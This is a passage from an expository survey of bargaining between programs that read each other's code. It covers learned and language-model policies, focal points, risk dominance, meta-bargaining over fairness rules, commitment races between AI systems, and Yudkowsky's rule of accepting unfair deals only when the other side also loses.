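The other algorithm, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), takes no rule as input. Each learner adjusts its strategy partly according to how the adjustment will affect what the other learns. In self-play, the average payoffs were 2.69 for Row and 1.34 for Column, and nearly every pair of policies was close to efficient. The payoffs clustered around (4, 1), (3, 1.5) and (2, 2), the outcomes that the utilitarian, Nash and inequity-averse rules select, respectively. Different runs ended up at different outcomes.

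In cross-play, which pairs policies from different runs, the LOLA policies averaged only 1.30 and 0.70, about the same as the 1.33 and 0.67 that players would average in the random equilibrium of the single game. Learning to cooperate with one partner therefore gave them almost no benefit with a new one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, LOLA policies from different runs cooperated with each other.

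In their later paper of November 2021, Stastny and colleagues added a more complicated game in which some policies mistook a different rule for defection. Two players move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. The players can take one coin only together, which gives the highest total payoff but benefits one of them more. One player can take the other coin alone. An inequity-averse rule lets the disadvantaged player take that coin from time to time. Some policies punished such moves as defection, although the other policy was following an impartial rule.

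The same paper tests a remedy in which each policy receives a set of acceptable rules and starts with one of them. If the opponent seems to be following a different rule, the policy picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only if it detects a real defection. In these tests, coordination failed only when the two sets had no rule in common.

A policy that accepts more rules is less likely to end up with nothing, but an opponent can exploit its flexibility by accepting only one rule, just as when players announce which outcomes they would accept. (A program can soften this trade-off by accepting an unfair deal only when the other side loses something too.)

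Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) later tested language models on bargaining problems in *Welfare Diplomacy*. They changed the rules of the board game Diplomacy so that each of the seven players scores a point for every supply centre they hold beyond their number of military units. Everyone can gain by disarming, but the players can divide the centres in many ways. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than random play and largely disarmed, though other players could exploit them. All seven players used the same model in the cooperative tests (a form of self-play), so these tests do not show how models with different ideas of a fair division would have fared.

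### Focal points and conventions

People who can't communicate often coordinate on an outcome because it stands out. Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. Focal points work well when the players want the same thing. In one game, each player gets 2 if both choose "high", 1 if both choose "low" and nothing otherwise. Radzvilas reports that people choose "high" over 90% of the time, although both choosing "low" is also an equilibrium.

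They can also work when the players' interests conflict. Another game from the same paper has equilibria with payoffs (6, 3), (3, 6) and (5, 5). Each player prefers a different equilibrium, but (5, 5) gives both more than the 4.5 they would expect from a coin flip between the other two. All four bargaining solutions choose (5, 5), so a designer can be fairly confident that the other designer will target it too.

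In the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2), more than one outcome stands out. Bach has the highest payoff and the highest total, Stravinsky has equal payoffs, and taking turns is a familiar compromise. Designers could also look beyond the payoffs and choose the composer who comes first in the alphabet, which is Bach. But a designer who writes programs for Column has no reason to prefer that rule to, say, choosing the composer born most recently, which is Stravinsky. A focal point requires the designers to notice the same feature and to expect each other to use it. If they know of several features, they can disagree about which one to use.

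A shared history could single out one efficient outcome if a population of players gradually settles on a convention. Hwang, Lim and colleagues study this in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, using games where two players from different populations each name a division and get nothing unless they name the same one. Players usually choose the best response to what the other population is doing, but occasionally do something else. Over a very long time, these rare deviations can move a population from one convention to another, and some conventions are harder to leave than others.

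Which convention lasts depends on how players deviate. If they are equally likely to try any other demand, the population spends most of its time near the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as earlier work by Peyton Young had shown. If they deviate only by asking for more, it settles near the Nash solution. If they are also less likely to make deviations that would lose them more payoff, it settles near the egalitarian solution. If deviations with larger losses are rarer but players may ask for less as well as more, the result is a rule nobody had proposed before.

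In laboratory experiments, 83% of deviations could be interpreted as attempts to get more, and costly deviations were less common. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the egalitarian rule is the most likely of the four to become the long-run convention, but the experiments were too short to observe a convention emerge. Designers who submit a program once have no history together in which a convention could form, so they can use one only if they already belong to a community that has one.

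### A public coin flip

In the symmetric battle of the sexes, the payoffs are (2, 1) at one concert and (1, 2) at the other. Choosing the concert with a fair coin that both programs can observe gives each player 1.5 on average. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all select this lottery. Under the utilitarian rule, it ties with both concerts and every other lottery between them, because the total payoff is always 3.

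For this to work, the designers must share the coin, both decide to use it, and give heads the same meaning. If heads means Bach to one program and Stravinsky to the other, the players never meet.

In an asymmetric game, the designers must also agree on the coin's weights. If the payoffs to Row and Column are (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for the other concert, Row wants the coin to choose Bach as often as possible and Column wants the opposite. The designers now disagree about a probability between 0 and 1 instead of about which concert to choose. Stastny and colleagues see the same difficulty in their scheme for announcing acceptable rules, which picks at random among the rules that both sides accept. The players may prefer different odds, which creates another bargaining problem.

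A shared signal still helps when the designers use different rules, because it can limit how often the programs crash. Suppose both programs for the hurried-driver game observe the same random number between 0 and 1, and both designers let low numbers favour Row. Row's designer uses the Nash rule with the crash as disagreement point, so Row's program insists when the number is below 0.60. Column's designer uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so Column's program yields when the number is below 0.54 and insists otherwise. The programs crash only when the number is between 0.54 and 0.60, which happens about 6% of the time. Row's expected payoff is 5.28 and Column's is 2.13, not far below the 5.34 and 2.37 they would get if both designers used the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

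If the designers swap rules, both programs yield in the gap between their thresholds instead of crashing. Nearly agreeing on the weights is therefore almost as good as fully agreeing, as long as neither program punishes the other for using a slightly different threshold. Agreeing on which player high numbers favour matters much more. If Column's designer lets high numbers favour Row and keeps the same odds, the programs crash about 46% of the time.

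### Nash's smoothed demand game

The Nash demand game has so many equilibria because a player who asks for one dollar too many gets nothing. In 1953, Nash proposed making this loss less abrupt by assuming that the players don't know exactly how much money there is. A slightly higher demand then brings a slightly higher risk of getting nothing, and each player has to weigh the extra money against that risk.

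Suppose Row demands 60 dollars and Column demands 40, both value dollars equally, and an extra dollar in either demand raises the risk of failure by 2 percentage points. By asking for one more dollar, Row gains about 1 dollar but loses 2% of 60, or 1.20, so Row should ask for less. Column gains about 1 dollar and loses 2% of 40, or 0.80, so Column should ask for more. When both demand 50, the gain and the loss are each about 1 dollar for both players.

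In general, if u₁(x₁) is Row's payoff from x₁ dollars and u₁′(x₁) is the extra payoff from one more dollar, the demands in equilibrium satisfy

u₁(x₁) / u₁′(x₁) = u₂(x₂) / u₂′(x₂).

As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash bargaining solution. Serrano stresses that each player considers only small changes in demand, so it doesn't matter what they would get if they could take everything.

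Besides a little uncertainty, the result requires that both players have the same beliefs about the amount of money and know how the other feels about risk. If Column's payoff is the square root of the dollars received, for example, the condition becomes x₁ = 2x₂, and Row gets about 67 dollars to Column's 33. The result also depends on the procedure. If a fixed rule divides any unclaimed money between the players, the shares in that rule determine which division they approach, so they could argue about those shares instead.

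Nash's argument faces a further obstacle with programs, because it assumes that when one player asks for a little more, the other's demand stays the same. Suppose both designers submit a copy-comparing program that demands 70 for Row and 30 for Column against a copy, and all 100 against any other program. If Column's designer switches to a program that demands 31, Row's program demands 100, and Column gets nothing unless the players turn out to have at least 131 dollars. Small changes in demand again have large consequences, so the 70–30 division remains a program equilibrium under slight uncertainty, as do many others.

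### Risk dominance

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare two equilibria that needs no uncertainty about the payoffs. For each equilibrium, they multiply the amounts the two players would each lose by switching alone. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. The idea is that players who are unsure about each other will lean towards the equilibrium where they would lose more by switching alone.

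Risk dominance picks the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. When the equilibria pay (15, 10) and (1, 11), and any mismatch pays nothing, the products are 150 and 11, so it picks (15, 10), which most people would consider reasonable. In the hurried-driver game, it picks the equilibrium where Row insists. Row would lose 6 by yielding and Column would lose 1 by insisting, so the product is 6. In the other equilibrium, each would lose 1, so the product is 1.

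In the battle of the sexes with payoffs (4, 1) at Bach and (2, 2) at Stravinsky, both products are 4. Row should choose Bach if Column chooses it with a probability above one third, and Column should choose Stravinsky if Row chooses it with a probability above one third. The tie follows from the same rescaling that makes the game symmetric.

When every mismatch gives the disagreement payoffs, the product of losses for each equilibrium being compared is its Nash product. Risk dominance therefore depends on the disagreement point, as the Nash rule does. If Column gets 0.5 from every mismatch, the products become 4 × 0.5 = 2 for Bach and 2 × 1.5 = 3 for Stravinsky. In a program game, the fallbacks determine the mismatch payoffs, so designers who plan to use risk dominance would first have to agree on fallbacks.

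They would also have to agree on when to apply it. In a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 1.5 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1, hunting hare is risk-dominant, although both hunters would prefer the stag. In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to the equilibrium that both players prefer, but in 1995 Harsanyi gave priority to risk dominance instead.

### Bargaining over the rule

If designers disagree about the rule, they could treat the disagreement as a game. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) analyses such a game, in which each player proposes a bargaining solution. If the proposals lead to different outcomes, the game removes every outcome that gives a player more than that player's own proposal does. It then applies both proposals to the remaining outcomes, repeating as necessary.

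Suppose that in the hurried-driver game, with a crash as the disagreement point, Row proposes the Nash rule and Column proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Row's proposal gives Row 5.83 and Column's gives Column 2.37, but no outcome gives them both that much. The game then removes every outcome that gives Row more than 5.83 or Column more than 2.37. The Nash rule still chooses the same outcome, because it is independent of irrelevant alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on the most each player can get, and Column's maximum has fallen by a larger proportion than Row's. It now gives Column 2.28, then 2.23 in the next round, and eventually 2.19, which is what the Nash rule gives Column.

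Column has therefore gained nothing by proposing a different rule. In van Damme's game, the Nash rule is the only one that is always an equilibrium proposal. Whether self-interest alone settles the choice of rule depends on which proposals the game allows. If Column instead proposed the egalitarian rule, which is also independent of irrelevant alternatives, neither side would ever concede. Van Damme's game doesn't allow every rule. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, constructs a different game that allows every rule, works for any number of players and again supports the Nash solution.

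The result also depends on the procedure. According to a review of *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's game so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule survives. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg 1997) modifies Chun's game so that only the egalitarian rule survives. Van Damme's original game also has a flaw, so designers cannot dismiss its rivals as badly built. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that the original can produce inefficient outcomes, and repairs it without changing which rule survives.

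Other procedures are designed to compromise between the rules. Marco Gil, Peris Ferrando and Subiza Martínez (1995), in *A mechanism for meta-bargaining problems*, propose one for players who disagree about which outcome is just, and derive it from a list of properties, much as Nash derived the product rule. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, propose one that improves the disagreement point step by step until the players reach an efficient outcome.

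A simple way to improve the disagreement point is to guarantee each player the lower of the two payoffs that the competing rules give them. In the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2), the utilitarian rule picks (4, 1) and the egalitarian rule picks (2, 2), so both give Row at least 2 and Column at least 1. If (2, 1) becomes the disagreement point, the egalitarian choice moves from (2, 2) to (2.67, 1.67). The utilitarian choice stays at (4, 1) because that rule ignores the disagreement point. Both rules now give Row at least 2.67, and as the players repeat the step, the egalitarian choice converges to (4, 1).

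The compromise therefore ends at the outcome the utilitarian wanted. This procedure raises the disagreement point, which favours rules that ignore that point, whereas Van Damme's removes options, which favours rules that ignore the removed options. A designer who understands this will prefer the procedure that leaves their favourite rule's choice unchanged, so designers who disagreed about rules will end up disagreeing about procedures instead. Programs that renegotiate after a clash have a similar problem, because they too need some function to select the new outcome.

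Ordinary bargaining procedures show the same pattern. Serrano describes a game in which two players take turns making offers, and the result approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. In another game, the players bid for the right to make the first offer, and the result is exactly the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A trivial procedure works for every rule. If all players accept the payoffs that the rule recommends, they get them, and otherwise they get something bad. Tennenholtz's copy-comparing programs work in much the same way, so they can enforce any of the four rules and give designers no reason to choose one over another.

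## Why reading the other program does not settle the choice

If Row's program is about to go to Bach and Column's to Stravinsky, both programs can detect this by reading each other's source code before they act, and the players would meet if exactly one program changed its plan. It therefore seems odd that such programs would ever end up at different concerts.

Each designer has to decide in advance, without seeing the other program, whether their own will be the one to change its plan. The right program to submit therefore depends on what the designer expects the other to submit, and two designers can have sensible expectations that are incompatible.

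### When insisting is the better bet

In the symmetric battle of the sexes, a player gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite concert, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 for sitting alone. Suppose a designer is choosing between a program that always insists and one that always yields, and thinks the other program will insist with probability p. Insisting gets 2 if the other program yields, so it is worth 2(1 − p) on average. Yielding gets 1 if the other program insists, so it is worth p. Insisting is better whenever

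2(1 − p) > p, or p < 2/3.

A designer with no idea what to expect might set p at 1/2. Insisting then has an expected payoff of 1 and yielding 0.5, so the designer insists. If the other designer reasons the same way, both insist and both get 0. Neither has made a mistake, because each expected to do better by insisting, even with an even chance of a clash.

The threshold varies from game to game. In the version of chicken where mutual yielding gives each player 3, insisting is better if p is below 1/2. In the Nash demand game, if the other program will demand either 70 or 30 dollars, demanding 70 is better than demanding 30 when the chance that it demands 70 is below 4/7. All these thresholds are high enough that two designers can each take the other's stubbornness quite seriously and still estimate its probability to be below them.

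A choice is optimal ex ante if it is best given what the chooser believed at the time, and optimal ex post if it is best given what the other player did. Insisting with p = 1/2 is optimal ex ante, but if the other program also insists, it is not optimal ex post, because yielding would have earned 1. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses this distinction to argue against the idea that highly capable players would never end up in conflict because conflict is costly for everyone. Because of that cost, the players will regret the conflict afterwards, but a player who was uncertain about the other may still have been right to risk it.

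### Subjective equilibrium

The designers in this example are not in a program equilibrium, since either could have gained by submitting a program that yields. They are in what game theorists call a subjective equilibrium, a term that DiGiovanni and colleagues take from a 1995 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Let β₁ be the first designer's beliefs about the second program, that is, a probability for each program the second designer might submit, and let β₂ be the second designer's beliefs about the first program. The programs p₁ and p₂ form a subjective equilibrium with these beliefs if

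- p₁ has the highest expected value of U₁(p₁, p₂) when the first designer draws p₂ from β₁, and
- p₂ has the highest expected value of U₂(p₁, p₂) when the second designer draws p₁ from β₂.

In a subjective equilibrium, the designers' beliefs about each other's programs need not be correct. If each designer is certain of the other's program and right about it, the subjective equilibrium is also a program equilibrium.

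DiGiovanni and colleagues show with their Scheduling Game, in which AI assistants arrange a meeting for two people, that conditional programs can fail in this way too. Each assistant picks one of three time slots, and the two people meet only if both assistants pick the same one:

| What the assistants pick | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pick slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both pick slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
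| **Both pick slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **They pick different slots** | 0 | 0 |

The first player prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2. Slot 3 is inefficient, but still better than not meeting.

Each designer might consider a rigid program that always picks their own favourite slot. They might also consider a conditional program, which picks the other player's favourite if the other program is the rigid one, and otherwise picks its own designer's favourite. The conditional program looks clever, because it takes advantage of opponents that yield and avoids a clash with the one that never will. A third option is to always pick the other player's favourite. The payoffs are:

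| | Second is rigid | Second is conditional | Second always yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First is rigid** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **First is conditional** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **First always yields** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the first designer finds the conditional program so sensible that they expect the second designer to submit it with probability 60%, and the rigid one with probability 40%. The rigid program is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the first designer, the conditional one 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the one that always yields exactly 1. The first designer submits the rigid program. The second designer has the mirror image of these beliefs and does the same. One assistant picks slot 1, the other picks slot 2, and they don't meet. (Programs that renegotiate after a clash could at least fall back on slot 3.)

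Each designer expected the other to be flexible and tried to exploit that. If just one had done so, the rigid and conditional programs would have formed a program equilibrium with payoffs of 3 and 1.

Thinking further ahead doesn't obviously help. The rigid program is the best reply to the conditional one, and no program does better against the rigid one than the conditional one does. Each further step of reasoning therefore switches a designer from one program to the other. Two designers who start from the same program and think equally far ahead will end up choosing the same program, and both will get zero, as the diagonal of the table shows.

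It also doesn't help if each designer knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Each designer can justify the rigid program by expecting the other to choose the conditional one, and can expect that because the other may be expecting the rigid one. Game theorists call strategies that can be justified this way rationalizable. David Pearce, who helped introduce the idea in 1984, observed that once a player has several reasonable strategies, the players' expectations may not match.

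Economists usually model uncertainty between players with Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which players don't know each other's private information, such as their payoffs, but do know how each would act on any given information. This doesn't help the designers, because they already know each other's payoffs and are unsure which program the other has chosen, which the equilibrium assumes they know.

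### Looking before choosing

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni (2026) tries to explain step by step why players who can make conditional commitments might still make incompatible demands. He considers three ways a player could try to make the demands compatible. The first is to look at the other program before choosing one's own.

The basic program game rules this out, since the designers submit their programs simultaneously. But suppose Row's designer has stored a program on a server that both sides trust, and Column's designer can inspect it before writing anything. The argument then runs as follows:

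1. Row's program, or Row's designer, can find out whether Column's designer looked.
2. Someone who looks probably does so in order to adapt to what they see, and someone who adapts will probably concede.
3. Row's designer therefore gains by adding a clause that demands more if Column's designer looked.
4. Column's designer can foresee this clause, and so expects a worse deal after looking than after choosing blind.
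5. Column's designer may therefore prefer not to look, and accept some risk of a clash.

In battle of the sexes, the clause would make Row's program play Bach whenever Column's designer has looked. Column's designer then does best to concede and gets 1 for certain. A designer who insists on Stravinsky without looking gets 2(1 − p) on average, where p is now the chance that Row's program insists against someone who hasn't looked. Not looking is therefore better if p is below 1/2.

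The clause is essential because without it, Row's program would treat everyone alike. Column's designer could then look, go wherever Row's program was going, and get 2 − p on average, which is never less than the 2(1 − p) from not looking.

The clause backfires against someone who looks and insists anyway, but by the same calculation as before, Row's designer benefits from including it if more than a third of those who look then concede. That seems safe to assume, because conceding is the best reply to a program that is certain to go to Bach. Even if programs can't detect who has looked, Row's designer can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as someone inspects the program.

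Looking can cost far more in the Nash demand game, because the clause can set a demand of 99 of the 100 dollars, which leaves 1 dollar for a designer who looks. A designer who demands 50 without looking earns more on average as long as the chance of a clash is below 98%.

Column's designer could read the other program but then choose as if they hadn't. Some decision theorists recommend a policy of this kind, called updateless, in which a player follows the plan they would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. This protects against ill-considered commitments, but as DiGiovanni points out in the 2023 essay, players still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. Because such a designer ignores what they read, they can't be exploited for having read it, but they also can't use it to avoid a clash.

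### Backing down after a clash

A designer who chooses a program without seeing the other designer's can still choose one that adjusts its demand. It could start with an ordinary demand, check whether this is compatible with the other program's demand, and ask for less if not. This follows the rules of the basic program game, since only the programs read each other. DiGiovanni argues that the other designer then gains by adding a clause that demands more from any program that backs down, just as when a designer looks at the other program before choosing.

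Suppose Column's designer plans to demand 50 of the 100 dollars, and has to decide whether the program should settle for whatever is left if the demands clash. Row's designer might submit any of three programs:

| | Column's program never backs down | Column's program backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's program always demands 50** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| **Row's program always demands 70** | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
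| **Row's program demands 99 from programs that back down, and 50 from others** | 50, 50 | 99, 1 |

Column gains $30 by backing down against the stubborn program in the middle row, but loses $49 by backing down against the opportunistic one in the bottom row. Backing down is therefore worthwhile only if Column's designer thinks the stubborn program is at least 1.6 times as likely as the opportunistic one.

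Column's designer has good reason to expect the opportunistic program, because it earns Row at least as much as either of the other two whatever Column's designer does. A designer who expects it should not back down, and both players then get 50.

Refusing to back down works here because the rigid demand happens to be 50. If both designers conclude that their programs should never back down, but one demands 50 and the other 60, neither program will adjust and both players will get nothing. The reasoning that protects a designer from exploitation does not determine which demand the program should hold to.

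### Reasoning alike

In the third way, neither designer has to look at the other's program or back down. If two designers think in exactly the same way, they will reach the same conclusions. A designer who knows this can choose a fair demand and be confident that the other is choosing it too. Under some decision theories, called acausal, players should take this kind of connection into account even though neither choice causes the other.

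For this to work, the designers must share what DiGiovanni calls a decision procedure, the whole process leading from a designer's evidence to a choice of program. Sharing a decision theory is not enough, because two designers who accept the same theory of rational choice may still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts when the ideal calculation is too hard. Even with the same procedure, they may reach different conclusions from different evidence.

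A small difference in how designers describe the situation can make their programs fail to coordinate. In the game of chicken with a hurried driver, suppose both designers accept the same decision theory, use the Nash bargaining solution, and let the same public random number decide who insists. Row's designer takes a crash as the disagreement point, so Row's program insists 60% of the time. Column's designer takes mutual yielding as the disagreement point, so Column's program yields only 29% of the time. Both programs insist when the number falls between the two thresholds, so the players crash about 31% of the time.

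Perfect similarity can also prevent coordination. In battle of the sexes, two designers who reason identically from mirror-image positions will both insist or both yield, unless their reasoning leads them to a way to break the symmetry, such as a public coin flip.

This third part of the argument is also more modest than the other two. The claim is only that nothing guarantees players will reason alike, not that they have a reason to avoid doing so.

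### Can rational players predict each other?

The argument so far assumes that designers are seriously uncertain about each other. DiGiovanni considers three reasons to think that rational players would not be.

Designers can learn from each other's past behaviour, even without reading each other's programs in advance. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who repeat a game indefinitely will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, if their initial beliefs don't rule out what the others actually do.

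DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour is compatible with too many forecasts. Suppose Row's designer has a record of Column's earlier negotiations. Column based those choices on beliefs about other people, and has presumably revised those beliefs since. The stakes may also have been lower, or a court may have been available to settle disputes. Several forecasts will fit the record equally well, and Row's designer can't tell from it which one applies to the new case.

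This reply is convincing for a single, unusual encounter, where the theorem also helps least because it concerns long repetition between the same players. The reply is much weaker for routine dealings. Drivers who meet at the same narrow bridge every morning have plenty of evidence about who will stop. The language models in the experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner reached approximate program equilibria, but they had several rounds to do so, unlike a designer who submits only once.

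Another objection is that rational players can predict each other by introspection. If both designers are rational, Row's designer can ask what they would do in Column's place. Pearce rejected this argument too, because it assumes there is only one rational thing to do in Column's place. DiGiovanni suggests instead that rational players fall into clusters whose members think alike, and that only members of the same cluster can predict each other accurately by introspection. With three clusters of equal size, two designers who meet at random could predict each other only a third of the time.

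Nobody knows how many such clusters there would be, but careful economists have studied the same bargaining problems for decades and still defend different solutions, which is some evidence that there would be more than one. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has argued that even telling everyone what everyone believes would not guarantee correct predictions, because the beliefs might be inconsistent with each other from the start.

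Finally, one could argue on empirical grounds that people's behaviour tends towards equilibrium. DiGiovanni calls this false, or at least in need of proof, since people often depart from equilibrium even in games far simpler than a choice among conditional commitments. That seems too sweeping, because people coordinate very well when one equilibrium is a clear focal point. For bargaining problems, however, the evidence favours DiGiovanni. In battle of the sexes, the LOLA policies that Stastny and colleagues trained did no better with a new partner than players who choose at random.

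Even if the objection were correct, designers who reliably reached an equilibrium could still clash regularly. In the equilibrium of battle of the sexes where both players randomize, they have correct beliefs about each other, yet they miss each other more often than they meet.

DiGiovanni concludes that we should ask what rational players would plausibly believe about each other, rather than which equilibrium they would reach. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who treats other players' acts as facts about an uncertain world, much like the weather. But this approach predicts very little until someone specifies which beliefs are plausible.

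### Why clashes are not inevitable

Agents that can read each other's programs may still make incompatible demands. This doesn't mean that conflict is inevitable or that it is rational to risk it. DiGiovanni says that both of these stronger claims seem false, and in the 2023 essay expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

Under many plausible beliefs, designers will choose compatible demands. Suppose each designer thinks the other program will demand 50 dollars with probability 60%, and 30 or 70 with probability 20% each. Demanding 70 is then worth 14 dollars on average, demanding 30 is worth 30, and demanding 50 is worth 40, so both designers demand 50 and their demands are compatible. This is also a subjective equilibrium, even though both designers overestimated the chance that the other program would demand 70.

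The argument also does not show that designers should always avoid information about the other program, because looking at it hurts them only if the other designer has a reason to treat them worse for looking. DiGiovanni warns against reducing the argument to a slogan such as "never move second", and imagines a player who ignores every offer that would benefit both sides because responding would mean moving second. A designer who wants to refuse a particular piece of information should be able to say how the other side would take advantage of their having it.

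### Commitment races

If players can commit at any time, instead of submitting their programs simultaneously, each may want to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how players who care only about the consequences of their actions give in to credible threats, because resisting would leave them worse off. They also make threats when they expect others to give in. In chicken, the first driver to throw their steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver sees this and must swerve to avoid a crash.

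If both drivers in a game of Chicken throw out their steering wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. Who commits first depends on who has learned of whose commitment, not just on clock time. A player who commits in the afternoon without knowing what the other did in the morning is not influenced by it, so the two commitments may clash.

In DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but it takes time for either to verify what the other has done:

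1. The first system locks in its demand for 60%.
2. The second system has not yet verified this, and locks in its own demand for 60%.
3. Each system verifies the other's commitment. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can lower its own.

Without the delay, the second system would have seen that only 40% was left and could have settled for that. A clash becomes more likely as the delay grows relative to the period in which the systems might commit. Suppose verification takes an hour and each system commits at a random moment in the same day. About 8% of the time, they commit within an hour of each other, so neither can verify the other's commitment before making its own. If both hurry to be first and commit at random moments within the same two hours, this rises to 75%.

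Making the commitment revocable, so that each system demands 60% unless it verifies an incompatible demand, may not resolve the conflict, because this is the program that backs down after a clash. As the agenda notes, a system may expect others to exploit a revocable demand by asking for more, and so decide to keep its own demand unconditional.

Players may also try to protect themselves by refusing to find out what the other has done. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) includes this among the moves available before bargaining starts. Suppose Row isn't ready to commit to a sophisticated program it is still working on. Column might commit to a high demand first, but only if it expects Row to see the commitment and give way. Row can remove that incentive by making itself unable to see what Column commits to. This is risky, because Column may do the same, and then neither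 learns about the other's commitment in time to adjust.

Kokotajlo also describes a race between players who mean to be fair. Two AI systems each commit early on to punishing anyone who tries to bully them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit. Years later they meet and end up at war. In the example where Column has little use for more than 50 dollars, Row could feel entitled to 67 dollars under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Column to 50 under the Nash rule. Together they would be claiming 117 dollars, 17 more than there is to divide.

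Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent players might make such a crude commitment. They would all be better off if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may do it before they have thought of the better commitment. It is unclear how strong this pressure is, and Kokotajlo is not certain that it is a serious problem. A player who sees the danger has a reason to wait, and the reason grows stronger the more likely it is that others are rushing too.

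The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) took the opposite view, arguing that players can easily resist each other's influence if they don't simulate each other until they have committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and claimed only that, if both sides race, the proposed solution can keep a small overlap in their commitments from turning into a disaster.

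## Accepting an unfair deal only when the other side also loses

If two programs insist on different ideas of fairness, both can end up with nothing. But a program that gives in to any firm demand encourages others to make them. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposes that a program may accept less than it considers fair, but only if the other player also gets less than the program considers fair for them.

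### A deal that neither side considers fair

In the four-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose Row's designer thinks (12, 12) is fair, while Column's designer thinks this favours Row and that (11, 13) would be fair. (The numbers are only illustrative. In the actual game, Column can get at most 12⅔ when Row gets 11.)

If Row's program accepted (11, 13), Column would get an extra point just for having a different idea of fairness, and other designers would have a reason to adopt the same idea. But Row's program can safely accept (10, 11):

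| Deal | Row's program, which considers (12, 12) fair | Column's program, which considers (11, 13) fair |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 | Accepts | Refuses, because Row gets more than 11 |
| 11, 13 | Refuses, because Column gets more than 12 | Accepts |
| 10, 11 | Accepts, because Column gets less than 12 | Accepts, because Row gets less than 11 |

To see why this gives Column's designer no reason to skew their idea of fairness, hold Row's program fixed:

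1. If Column's program accepts (12, 12), Column gets 12.
2. If it holds out for (11, 13), Row's program refuses.
3. The best remaining deal that both accept is (10, 11), so Column gets 11.
4. Holding out has therefore cost Column 1 point.

The argument works whether Column's designer believes (11, 13) is fair or only pretends to, so Row's program doesn't need to determine which. It also works in reverse, since with Column's program fixed, Row would get 11 by accepting (11, 13) but gets only 10 by holding out for (12, 12). Each side thinks the other is being unreasonable, but both prefer (10, 11) to the 8 each would get without a deal.

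Yudkowsky adds a similar condition for when bargaining fails. A player should then accept less than their equilibrium payoff (8 here) only if the other player also gets less than their own equilibrium payoff. This rules out paying a blackmailer, who would profit from the payment.

### How two lists meet

A program needs more than one compromise ready, because its designer doesn't know what the other program will treat as fair. Yudkowsky suggests a list of acceptable deals that starts with the fair one and gets worse for both players at every step. His example begins with (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98).

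Suppose the players have 200 points to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Row's program uses this list. Column's designer considers (95, 105) fair and uses the same steps with the roles exchanged, so that each step costs Column 2 points and Row 1:

| Step | Row's list | Column's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 100 | 95, 105 |
| 1 | 98, 99 | 94, 103 |
| 2 | 96, 98 | 93, 101 |
| 3 | 94, 97 | 92, 99 |
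| 4 | 92, 96 | 91, 97 |
| 5 | 90, 95 | 90, 95 |

The lists meet at (90, 95). Programs that can read each other's lists can find this deal without going through the steps one by one. Lists with different starting points may have no entry in common, so a commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests replacing each list with a continuous function from a player's own payoff to the most it will let the other player get.

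If Column's designer claims still more, Column gets less:

| What Column's designer claims is fair | Result against Row's list | Result against a program that accepts any claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 95, 105 | 90, 95 | 95, 105 |
| 90, 110 | 80, 90 | 90, 110 |

For each extra point it claims, Column loses a point against Row's list and gains a point against a program that accepts anything. Exaggerating therefore benefits Column only if more than half of the programs it might face accept anything.

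If each step in both lists instead lowers the other player's payoff by only a tenth as much as the designer's own, the same disagreement ends at about (94.4, 99.4). That is much better for both than (90, 95), but exaggerating now benefits a designer once more than a tenth of opponents are pushovers. In general, the share of pushovers that the rule can withstand equals the ratio of the other player's loss to the designer's own at each step, which is a half in the first case and a tenth in the second.

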